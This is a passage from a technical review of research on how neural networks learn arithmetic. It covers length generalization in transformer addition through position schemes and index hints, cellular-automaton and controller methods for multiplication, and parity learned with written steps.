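Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm also depends on which mappings between the two are allowed. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, map its variables onto the network's hidden states and check that changing a variable has the same effect in both. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can pass this check on any network that solves the task.

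The theorem also requires that the possible inputs be countable, that every layer preserve all the information about the input and be able to produce every output, and that the network be large enough for the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for modern networks, though some can fail.

Their experiments show that the problem arises in practice. One task was to complete sentences in which one named person gives something to another. With a flexible enough mapping, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model had been trained. But the flexible mappings failed on test sentences with names that were not in the data used to fit them. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect match in their theorem as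 a form of extreme overfitting.

In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that, in a minimal sense, such a network implements every algorithm. But they argue that an implementation explains a network's behaviour only if it helps predict what the network will do on inputs researchers have not yet examined. A mapping that follows how the network works should help with this, but a contrived one is unlikely to.

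The theorem is a weak objection to the multiplication study, because a probe with one list of weights per column is far too simple to match whatever algorithm a researcher chooses. But simple linear maps can also mislead, as the carry experiment in Llama-3.1-8B shows. The reply from Geiger and colleagues is more relevant. It implies that the storage account should be judged by its predictions, such as which digit results from copying one stored pair, or how the network fails when an operand has a fifth digit.

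### What the analysis added to 1% and 100%

The accuracy figures show that training with removed steps works where training on answers alone fails. Based on their analysis, Bai and colleagues hypothesized that the failing network lacked the running column value and the connections needed to compute it. The network trained on the running value reached 99% accuracy, which supports this hypothesis but does not prove that the network trained with removed steps uses that value.

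## Addition tested on operands longer than those trained on

Researchers have often tested addition networks on operands longer than those in training, but they have rarely done this with multiplication. Even a small network can fully learn the column rule for addition, so these tests show what else it needs to add longer numbers.

### From two digits to three

A column in an addition has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which together contain all 200 cases. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

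With so few cases, a random hold-out test is too easy, because the sums left after holding out a random fifth still contain every case. Shintani wrote a program that looks up each column in the sums it has seen, and it solved every held-out problem. The program solved none when the held-out sums were instead those in which a carry passes along a chain.

Shintani padded the training sums with zeros, as in 49+07=056. A network with a separate learned vector for each position in the text got 92% of them right. When Shintani added one more zero to every number, as in 049+007=0056, the score fell to 0.08%. Both figures are averages over five training runs.

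The sums were the same, but their digits were in different positions. The equals sign was where the tens digit of the answer had always been in training, and the last three characters were at positions that training had never used. Training had included nothing from which the network could learn that a digit in the third position can play the same role as one in the second.

Training on both layouts raised the score on the padded sums to 44% but lowered it on the original ones to 59%. The network still got every real three-digit sum wrong when the tens column produced no carry. Shintani then added training examples aimed at one error at a time, and a different error became visible after each fix.

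- **The hundreds digit as a carry flag.** The largest two-digit sum is 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit in training was always 0 or 1 and showed only whether the tens column had carried. On three-digit sums, the network still strongly preferred this flag to the true digit. Targeted examples reversed the preference, while the same number of extra familiar sums did not.
- **Failed recombination.** The network now got the top two answer digits right in 31% to 69% of problems, depending on the carries, but the whole answer right in less than 5%. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits helped most, raising exact match to between 54% and 70%. Practice on the upper digits alone barely helped.
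- **Errors in the tens digit.** In a slightly larger network, 95% to 97% of the wrong answers with correct top digits were wrong only in the tens. The tens digit tended to be too low when its column produced no carry and too high when it did. More targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest group of sums from 66% to 82%.

These networks are tiny, with either one layer and hidden states of 16 numbers or two layers and hidden states of 32. The later scores also measure how much extra examples help, not how well a network handles longer operands without them. The layout result is the most informative because only the format changed. It shows that a network trained on every digit rule can still fail to apply the rules when the digits change position.

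### Telling the network which digits belong together

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical length test. It trains networks on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, then tests them on sums of 20, 25 and so on up to 60 digits. To score an exact match, a network must also stop in the right place.

Addition requires finding the right digits and adding them with the carry, as Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. Finding the digits is harder. When they trained networks on sums of up to ten digits and tested them on sums of 11, the networks often added a neighboring digit instead of the correct one. Most progress on longer sums has come from making the right digits easier to find.

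#### Relative positions

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained networks on sums of up to five digits. The best network with a separate vector for each position got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. They also trained networks with relative positions, which give the attention heads the distance between two tokens instead of the position of each. One such network got 99.9% right at ten digits, 97% at 15 and 21% at 20.

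Jelassi and colleagues also tested addition without carries, where 99 and 35 give 24. The networks with a vector for each position still failed on longer numbers, so carries were not the cause of the first failure. These networks almost always got the leftmost five digits right, which are the positions they were trained on. They seemed to have learned the rule separately for each position.

#### Index hints

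A more direct method is to label the digits. With index hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, so the network can find the digits it needs by matching letters. During training, the labels in each sum start from a random letter, so short sums also give practice with the letters that long sums need.

Zhou and colleagues combined these hints with answers written with the units digit first and a flexible form of relative position encoding. They also randomised the position numbers in training so that large ones would not be new at test time. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, their best network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without index hints, none of the position encodings they tried extended to longer sums.

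#### Shared position numbers

Index hints double the length of the text, and the network has to write them as well as the answer. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, put the same information into the position numbers instead. For 653 + 49 = 702, they pad the operands, write the answer with its units digit first and number the tokens as follows.

| | First operand | Plus | Second operand | Equals | Answer, units first |
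|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 6 5 3 | + | 0 4 9 | = | 2 0 7 0 |
| Position number | 6 7 8 | 9 | 6 7 8 | 9 | 8 7 6 5 |

The three units digits, 3, 9 and 2, all have position number 8. The starting number is random during training, so the training sums together cover the whole range of position numbers even though each sum is short.

Suppose the network has written 2 and 0 and must now produce the hundreds digit, 7. The digits numbered 6 are 6 and 0, which add to 6. To find the carry, the network can use the tokens numbered 7, which are 5, 4 and the 0 just written. Since 5 + 4 is 9 but the written digit is 0, that column must have received a carry and totalled 10. It therefore passes on a carry of 1, and 6 + 1 gives 7. This step needs only five tokens, however long the operands are.

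Cho and colleagues found that one attention head in a trained one-layer network attended to the two digits needed for the sum without the carry, and the other head to the three tokens needed for the carry. These attention patterns fit the proposed method, but they are not causal evidence that the network uses it.

After training on sums of up to 30 digits, the networks stayed above 95% accuracy on sums of up to 200 digits, the longest the researchers tested. When the researchers tested index hints themselves, the method worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely from 70.

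*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* independently proposes a similar scheme, Abacus embeddings, in which position numbers restart with each operand. The paper reports training on sums of up to 20 digits without padding them to equal length. Average accuracy on longer sums, up to 100 digits, was 92.9% with a standard network and 99.1% with one that applies the same layers more than once and receives the question again along the way.

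#### More than two numbers

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) extended shared position numbers to sums of many operands. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, each padded and written with the units digit first. Every token has two position numbers, one for its column and one that links each operand to the running total it is added to.

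Cho and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add two to ten operands of up to ten digits each. A two-layer network with two heads per layer got at least 90% of problems right for every combination of operand count and length up to 30 operands of 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, including the running totals. When the networks answered without running totals, accuracy outside the trained range was close to zero, even with shared position numbers. Cho and colleagues explain that the network must then look at one digit from every operand at once to produce each answer digit.

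The table compares these results.

| Method | Longest in training | Longer test | Exact match | How the score combines runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues: relative positions | 5 digits | 15 digits | 97% | Mean of 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues: index hints | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% | Best of 10 |
| *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*: Abacus | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 99.1% | Mean of 3 |
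| Cho and colleagues (2024): shared position numbers | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% | Median of 8 |
| Cho and colleagues (2025): shared numbers and running totals | 10 operands of 10 digits | 30 operands of 30 digits | At least 90% | Median of 6 |

### How the choice of test changes the result

Reported accuracy on longer operands depends heavily on whether researchers give the best training run or the median. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* reports that results with this method ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. The best of ten runs shows that a network can learn to add long numbers, but the median is a better guide to how a typical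 run performs.

Choosing which saved version of a network to report can also improve results on long sums. For each run, Cho and colleagues (2024) reported the version with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, although the network never trained on sums of that length. This choice could affect the reported accuracy, because Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on long sums can change considerably during training while accuracy at trained lengths stays the same.

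Studies often report how many times longer the test operands were than the training operands. By that measure, going from 5 digits to 15 is better than going from 40 to 100, although the second network adds much longer numbers. The ratio also depends on the trained length, in opposite directions for two of the methods:

| Longest in training | Longest handled by Zhou and colleagues | Longest handled by Cho and colleagues (2024) |
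|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 (1.0 times) | 70 (7.0 times) |
| 20 digits | 25 (1.25 times) | 135 (6.75 times) |
| 30 digits | 45 (1.5 times) | 200 (6.7 times) |
| 40 digits | 100 (2.5 times) | 200 (5.0 times) |

The figures of 100 and 200 are the longest lengths tested, so the last two ratios for shared position numbers could be too low. But when Cho and colleagues trained networks on up to 160 digits, the networks reached 500, a ratio of only about 3. Nevermann and Gros (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Distance generalization in transformers*, where networks copied tokens after a delay. Training on a wider range of delays let them handle longer delays, but the gain was smaller in proportion to the training range.

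Exact match also becomes stricter as answers get longer. If a network gets each digit right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves 99.4% of five-digit sums but only 90% of 100-digit ones. Accuracy can therefore fall this much even if the network still follows the correct procedure. In most of the networks that Zhou and colleagues trained, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit.

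Long carry chains also become more common as operands get longer. The one-layer network studied by Quirke and Barez used only three columns to compute each digit, which is enough for about 98.7% of random five-digit sums. The same rule would solve about 64% of random 100-digit sums. Testing on longer operands can therefore expose a shortcut that shorter tests miss, even when the sums are not chosen for their carries.

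Carries cause more errors in some formats than in others. Jelassi and colleagues found that almost all errors on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. Zhou and colleagues found that errors were about equally common with and without a carry. A likely reason for the difference is that the networks of Zhou and colleagues wrote the units digit first and could infer each carry from the digits already written, while those of Jelassi and colleagues produced all the digits at once.

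Padding can give a network information about the test. Jelassi and colleagues padded short training numbers with blank tokens up to the test length, so their networks saw the full-length layout during training. Cho and colleagues padded with zeros only as far as each sum required. Their small networks were nearly perfect with padding and the answer written units first, but the networks made some errors even at trained lengths when no numbers were reversed.

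How operand lengths are sampled also matters. Nine in ten numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 99,999 have five digits, so many studies choose the length first and then the digits. Some test only operands of equal length, which leaves out sums like 653 + 49, where the network also has to detect that one number has run out of digits. The Abacus experiments tested every pair of lengths up to 100 digits.

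Even a few long examples in training change what a test on longer operands measures. Jelassi and colleagues trained a network to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three, and it failed when the first number had six. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a first number of 35 digits, the network solved close to 100% of 35-digit problems. But when the added examples covered only even lengths, the network succeeded only at even lengths, so it had not learned a single procedure for all lengths.

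### Self-improvement and related tasks

The position schemes date from 2023 and 2024. More recent work has looked for ways to extend a network's range without labelling the digits.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a network on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. They gave it no position information, so it could infer the order of tokens only from the fact that each position has access only to the tokens before it. The network then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits, and they added its answers to the training data without checking them. They repeated this with 18 digits, then 19, and so on. The final network was nearly perfect up to 100 digits.

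The network received no correct answers to sums longer than 16 digits, but it did train on longer sums using its own answers, so the result is not comparable with a single jump from 16 digits to 100. It had to extend its range by one digit many times in a row, with few enough errors that the next round of training did not rely on bad answers. On harder tasks, such as multiplication with written steps, errors built up, and Lee and colleagues had to discard unusually short answers or keep only those on which several networks agreed.

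Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained networks on addition up to 16 digits together with related tasks up to 32 digits. In one experiment, the related tasks were to add each column without carries and to mark where carries occur. These networks often correctly added numbers of up to 32 digits, while networks trained on addition alone failed soon after 16. Training on subtraction up to 32 digits helped in the same way.

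Training on examples of copying the first operand did not help, even though they were just as long and used the same format. The network therefore had to be trained on a similar computation, not just on longer inputs. Cai and colleagues also found that the two tasks tended to use the same attention heads when the transfer worked. The effect varied between five runs that differed only in their starting weights, and accuracy at 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training.

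Pretraining on text also helped. Cai and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of the language model SmolLM-360M and trained each one on addition. Later checkpoints generalized better to longer sums, although the model could not do this form of addition before it was trained on it.

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) says that transformers in earlier work reached two to three times the trained length, with high but imperfect accuracy. That range fits the results for adding many operands but is too low for adding two numbers, where transformers with shared position numbers reached more than six times the trained length.

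*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a different kind of network, a small controller that learns from a record of every step in a calculation, not just from answers. After training on sums of at most three digits, several of these controllers added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. For binary addition, 25 to 75 worked examples were enough. Similar networks in the 2025 experiments, trained only on questions and answers, needed to train on binary sums of up to 20 digits. Step records also made it possible to learn decimal addition.

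These controllers are not transformers, and their design suits repeating one rule. Even so, they could have reproduced every training example without learning a general method. The researchers built other controllers that did this, so something in the training process must have favoured rules that also work on longer operands.

### Predicting which tasks extend

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer will probably solve a task on inputs longer than those it was trained on if two conditions hold. The first is that the task can be solved at every length by a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that transformers can easily learn. The second is that the training data are varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only on inputs like those in training.

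The conjecture fits the results for addition. RASP-L restricts arithmetic on positions, so lining up the digits of two numbers takes a complicated program. With index hints, the program only has to find matching letters. Writing the units digit first also simplifies the program, because each carry depends on nearby digits.

Xinting Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). They consider an idealised form of training that always selects the simplest network consistent with the examples. For tasks with a suitable solution, such training produces a network that works on longer inputs once the training examples are long enough. Izzo, Nichani and Lee later estimated that the examples must be roughly long enough to reproduce everything the network will have to do on longer inputs.

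Real training does not always find the simplest solution, as the ten networks of Zhou and colleagues show. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) gives an example from sorting, where networks learned one of two methods and only one method worked on longer lists. With very small starting weights, each method appeared in about half the runs, but with very large ones, nearly every network learned the method that fails on longer lists. The large differences between addition runs may have a similar cause, but no one has identified two such methods for addition.

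*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about ordinary training on a different task, in which one-layer networks track a changing state and write down each step. When only one change leads from one given state to another, as only one move takes a clock hand from 3 to 7, the trained network extends to much longer sequences. When many changes do, as many different shuffles take a card from first place to third, the network extends only to a fixed multiple of the trained length, because irrelevant earlier steps draw attention away from the ones it needs.

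Huang, Wen and colleagues also prove that repeatedly training the network on its own answers can overcome this limit, doubling the length it can handle each round. This supports Lee and colleagues' general approach, but the proof does not cover addition because it requires changes that can be undone. A column such as 7 + 8 produces a carry whether or not it receives one, so the incoming carry cannot be recovered from the outgoing one.

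### What the network learns and what the format supplies

Cho and colleagues (2024) explicitly aim to build the known structure of addition into the network. They give digits that belong together the same position number and pad the operands to equal length. The network still has to learn the 200 cases of the column rule and apply them in every column. Shintani's results suggest that lining up the digits is the harder part, since a network trained on all 200 cases failed when the digits moved.

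The position scheme is not enough on its own, however. Shintani also tried a simplified version of shared position numbers, and the networks using it got none of the two-digit sums right in the three-digit layout. Those networks were very small and had trained at only one length, while Cho and colleagues trained on a wide range of lengths. Training on many lengths may teach a network to use the same rule in every column.

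Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with two heads and shared position numbers can add numbers whose maximum length grows exponentially with the size of its hidden states. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Without any position information, a one-layer network cannot distinguish a question from a rearrangement of its digits when it produces the first token of the answer, so its best possible score is 6.2% on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums.

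Deeper networks can learn positions without a built-in position scheme. The six-layer network of Lee and colleagues had no such scheme, so it had to learn to line up the digits. Its success is better evidence that a transformer can learn both to line up digits and to add them. But because it was trained on almost every length along the way, it is weaker evidence that a transformer can add operands much longer than those it was trained on.

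The answer format also helps these networks. They train on questions and final answers, but an answer written with the units digit first also serves as written working for the carries. This helps less in multiplication, where a written digit often doesn't determine the carry. When Cho and colleagues (2025) trained networks to multiply numbers of up to ten digits without written steps, none of the position schemes produced a network that could handle the full trained range. With written steps and shared position numbers, the networks extended to multiplying 20-digit numbers by 15-digit numbers, with a median accuracy of about 79%.

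## Multiplication extended to thousands of digits by learned local rules

Two systems from 2026 multiply numbers hundreds of times longer than any in their training data. Each system learns a small rule and applies it for as many steps as the problem needs, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Both systems also learned from much more than questions and answers.

### Adding up a grid of partial products

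In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (March 2026), Zichao Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to multiply binary numbers. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same rule, which uses only a cell's own value and those of its neighbours. In the neural version, a small network learns the rule.

To multiply two n-digit binary numbers, a program first works out every partial product and writes a_i × b_j in row i, column j of the grid. It leaves n empty rows below for the rest of the answer. Each step then does two things:

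- **Diagonal movement.** Every number outside column 0 moves one row down and one column to the left.
- **Carrying.** Each cell in column 0 keeps the remainder after its value is divided by 2 and passes the whole-number part to the cell below. Numbers arriving from column 1 are then added.

A diagonal move leaves i + j unchanged, so the product a_i × b_j reaches column 0 in row i + j. The rows of column 0 therefore correspond to the columns in a written multiplication.

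Wei's example is 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary. Rows 0 and 2 of the starting grid contain 1, 1, 1, and the other rows contain zeros. Column 0 then changes as follows.

| Step | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Start |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Products from column 1 arrive |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Products from column 2 arrive |
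| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Row 2 carries 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Row 3 carries 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Row 4 carries 1 |

The answer, read from row 5 up to row 0, is 100011, which is 32 + 2 + 1 = 35. A sixth step changes nothing, so the process stops.

In longer problems, carrying begins while products are still being added, which keeps the numbers small. A cell in column 0 can keep at most 1, receive a carry of at most 1 and receive one product of at most 1, so it never exceeds 3. Even 7 × 7 produces a 3, so longer operands create no new cell values. In ordinary multiplication, by contrast, the running column values grow with the length of the operands.

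### Training on single steps

Wei's network has 321 parameters and takes a block of 3 × 3 cells as input. For each training example, a program picks two numbers of 2 to 6 bits, runs the correct rule for a random number of steps and trains the network to predict the next state. Every training state therefore comes from a correct run, although Wei describes the method as training on all possible intermediate states. Many of the training states are finished answers, which teach the network to leave a finished answer unchanged.

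During testing, the network takes its own output as the input to the next step. After each step, a program rounds every value to a whole number and replaces negative values with 0, so small errors cannot build up.

The input also makes carrying easier to learn. Along with each value v, the network receives cos(πv), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. With both numbers available, the carry rule needs only addition and scaling:

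remainder = (1 − cos(πv)) / 2

carry = (v − remainder) / 2

The positions just outside the grid hold −1, so the network can identify the cells in column 0. It still has to learn which neighbours to add and where to carry.

Training took 15 seconds and succeeded with all ten random seeds. The network got every sampled problem right at every tested length up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,234 decimal digits, per operand. When the network had only 81 parameters, training succeeded with three of ten seeds.

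Above 16 bits, Wei tested 50 random pairs at each length, which alone can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 6%. But a 4,096-bit problem has about 34 million cells, and the network updates each one more than 4,000 times, so the rule was tested far more than the number of problems suggests.

Random pairs leave out one kind of hard case, in which a carry has to travel far. The last products in a 4,096-bit problem reach column 0 at step 4,095, and the runs ended at about step 4,106, so any remaining carries could travel only about ten places. A problem such as 171 × 3 is harder for its size. Its binary column sums, lowest first, are 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the carry from the 2 has to pass through all seven columns above it. Wei reports no multiplication test on problems chosen to have such long carries.

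Because cell values stay between 0 and 3, there are only several thousand possible 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, and a network that handles all of them correctly will multiply correctly at every length. Checking them all could settle the matter, but Wei does not report doing so. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports this kind of check on a small pretrained vision-language model. A program lays out the problem and shows the model three cells at a time. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the program writes them down and moves on.

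Mohsenvand proved that, if the program is correct, the model is exact at every length if and only if it is exact on the 2,446 views the program can give it. The model was exact on all of them. The proof requires that a step cannot read earlier steps. If it can, as in explicit chain-of-thought, no finite set of tests is enough.

### Transformers and Mamba on the same grid

Wei used the same grid and single-step training for three small transformers with different position schemes and for Mamba, which scans its input in order instead of using attention. All four predicted single steps with 100% accuracy, but they got no products right when they had to apply the step repeatedly to operands longer than those in training.

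Wei concludes that these networks cannot repeat the learned step reliably. Wei suggests this is because attention divides its weight among all the cells, so a pattern learned on a small grid changes on a larger one. Mamba processes the grid as a single line, which separates neighbouring cells.

However, longer operands need both more steps and a larger grid (512 cells at 16 bits, compared with 72 at 6 bits), so either could have caused the failures. Wei does not report single-step accuracy on the larger grids, so the networks may have failed at the first step. Wei also reports 100% single-step accuracy for every model, which is doubtful for a fifth network in the comparison. That network receives only one cell at a time, so it has no information about what will arrive from a neighbour.

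*Sketchpad* suggests that how much a model sees at each step matters more than whether it uses attention. Six of its model's 24 layers use full attention, but the model sees only three cells at each step. The model solved all 220 problems in a test with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20 digits. It is vastly larger than Wei's transformers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A controller trained on recorded actions

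The method that produced controllers for adding 5,000-digit numbers in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, published in November 2026, also works for decimal multiplication, which Wei did not test. Each controller moves around an unlimited grid one cell at a time. At each step it reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there and either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. Apart from the grid, its only memory is a list of numbers, h. When it reads symbol x, it calculates:

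- New memory = A_x h
- Scores for what to write = B_x h
- Scores for where to move = C_x h

Training sets the tables of weights A_x, B_x and C_x for each symbol. The controller then chooses the symbol and the move with the highest scores.

The training examples are recordings of a hand-written program that carries out the school method on the grid. Each recording shows what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved at every step, but not its internal state. The controller therefore has to learn what to remember, such as a carry, which changes the correct action for the same symbol.

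| Task | Recordings | Longest operands in training | Longest tested | Training schedules that reached the test limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

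The nine schedules for each task differed in how long training lasted and how gradually the learning rate rose at the start. To reach the limit, a controller had to predict every action correctly on ten random problems and on every pair of operands that each repeat a single digit, such as 777…7 × 999…9. Multiplying two 1,000-digit strings of nines takes 15,012,991 actions.

In these tests the controller followed the correct recording and predicted the next action at each step. One wrong prediction counted as failure, so a controller that passed should also solve the problem by itself, apart from possible differences in rounding. Repeated digits exposed errors that did not appear on random problems. All nine binary addition controllers passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits.

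The researchers also extracted explicit procedures from some of the trained controllers by grouping similar memory states from sample runs, which gave a finite table of states and actions. Proofs written by GPT-6 Astra show that the tables for addition and multiplication give the right answer for operands of any length. This goes well beyond what researchers have established about multiplication inside transformers.

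The proofs apply to a trained controller itself only if further runs would add nothing new to its table. For binary addition, the table stopped changing by the fourth of 100 sample runs. For decimal multiplication, it was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000, so the evidence that the table is complete is weaker.

### Is long-range dependency part of multiplication?

Wei attributes the long-range dependencies that Bai and colleagues identified to writing the operands as one line of digits and processing them with a fixed-depth transformer. Wei calls a dependency a "mirage" if another combination of layout and architecture removes it and also gives a simpler rule that works on longer inputs. Wei argues that the grid and the cellular automaton do both.

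The first condition is easy to meet, as Wei acknowledges, because any computation can be broken into local steps. Wei also does not count it as a long-range dependency when information travels from cell to cell over many steps. But the answer still depends on distant digits, whatever the layout. In binary, 170 × 3 is 0111111110 and 171 × 3 is 1000000001, so changing the lowest digit of one operand changes all ten digits of the answer.

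Under local rules, information takes more steps to travel farther. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a similar automaton to add 16-bit numbers and tested it on million-bit numbers. It got a random sum right in 22 steps. It also correctly added 1 to a string of a million ones, but this took 1,000,001 steps because the carry had to cross the whole number.

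Wei's argument is stronger as a claim about difficulty. Multiplication may be hard for a transformer because it has to combine a lot of distant information in a few layers, and a network that can take more steps has an easier task at each one. The experiment supports this, but the grid also makes the task easier. Each digit of one operand has to be multiplied by every digit of the other, and a program lays out these partial products before the network starts, about 16.8 million of them for 4,096-bit operands. The network learns to add them up, while a transformer also has to learn which digits to combine.

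Training also supplies the correct next state for every example. Wei treats layout and architecture as inseparable, but the training signal is a separate choice. The result shows that a network can learn a short rule from small examples and use it on much larger ones. Because Wei did not train the automaton on final answers alone, the result neither shows that final answers are enough nor refutes the diagnosis of Bai and colleagues.

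### Local rules learned from final answers

An older system gives better evidence about final-answer training. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained a network that resembles a cellular automaton on binary multiplication, using only questions and answers. They wrote the operands one after the other, with no partial products. The network applied the same local layers once for each input symbol, so longer problems got more steps.

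After training on operands of up to 20 bits, the best Neural GPU networks made no errors in tests of up to 2,000 bits, 100 times the trained length. Wei's factor of 683 is therefore at most about seven times the previous best, not two orders of magnitude above it as Wei states. The Neural GPU also shows that a model can learn to multiply numbers much longer than those in training without a grid of partial products or training on intermediate steps.

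Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks for each task, starting with short operands and moving on to longer ones, but usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) reports a more reliable version, in which every trained model handled inputs 100 times longer than those in training with less than 1% error.

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) found that even networks that scored well on long random problems had not learned an exact method. One network got more than 99% of random 100-digit decimal products right, but failed on 2 × 2 when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. In addition, most networks failed on long carries. Of 1,121 decimal networks that differed only in their random seed, 94% got at least half of their problems wrong once a carry travelled more than about seven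 to nine digits, while the best network handled carries of up to 112 digits.

A more recent experiment shows that a local rule can learn to pass carries along without being taught to. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained cellular automata on binary addition and corrected only the cells that hold the answer. Automata trained on operands of up to three bits got at least 98% of answer bits right on operands of up to eight bits.

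Inside the trained automata, the carry moved as a wave and took about 3.5 steps to pass each bit. In one eight-bit automaton, Zhechev and Walas set a single hidden channel to zero at every step. The automaton still solved 90% of the sums without carries, but only 18% of those with a carry chain of three or more bits. This is causal evidence that it used the channel for carrying. When the researchers ran four automata past the number of steps used in training, three lost most of their correct answers by step 256.

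## Parity and state tracking learned by removing steps

Researchers have examined training with removed steps more closely on parity and modular counting, which are simpler than multiplication. On these tasks they can prove that this training works under certain conditions, and they can make the inputs unusual without making them longer.

### Two tasks and their written steps

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the harder version of the task, only some positions count, and the network has to learn which ones from examples. Suppose the first, third and fourth positions count. In the input 1 0 1 1 0, all three of those bits are 1, so the answer is 1. The written steps can be the running parity after each of those bits, which is 1, then 0, then 1.

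A modular counter starts at 0 and adds each input in turn, keeping only the remainder. Modulo 5, the inputs 3, 4, 1 and 4 produce the states 3, 2, 3 and 2. The last state is the answer, which depends on every input. Tasks like this are called state tracking because each new state depends only on the previous state and the next input. Carries in addition work the same way, since each carry depends only on the previous carry and the next pair of digits.

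Both tasks can also be solved more quickly by adding all the inputs first and taking one remainder at the end. The four inputs above add up to 12, and 12 modulo 5 is 2.

### Weights that exist and weights that training can find

A one-layer network can represent the parity of a hidden subset. It needs equal weights on the hidden positions, zero weights elsewhere and an MLP that determines whether the resulting count is odd. This does not mean that training can find these weights.

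Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that training on answers alone can fail to find them in any reasonable time. Their result applies under these conditions:

- The hidden subset is random, and its size grows in proportion to the length of the input.
- The input bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
- Training learns about the examples only through the gradient of the average loss, which contains small errors.
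- The size of the network's gradients and the number of updates grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

The trained network then does almost no better than one that always outputs the midpoint between the two possible answers. The result is strongest when the number of examples grows exponentially with the input length. With fewer examples, the proof covers only a limited number of updates, which depends on the dataset's size.

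Parity is hard to learn because knowing only part of the subset doesn't help predict the answer. With 32 hidden positions among 64 bits, a network that has found 31 of them still does no better than chance. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and the parities of any two agree on exactly half of all inputs. The average gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, so a tiny error can hide the difference. This lack of credit for partial work follows from the mathematics of parity, whereas in multiplication it is only a likely explanation for the failure on middle digits.

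Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, can solve parity by finding the subset from about as many examples as there are bits. It can combine individual examples, whereas gradient training in this proof uses only an average over them. The proof also assumes that an adversary can choose the errors in the gradient, so it does not show that ordinary training must fail.

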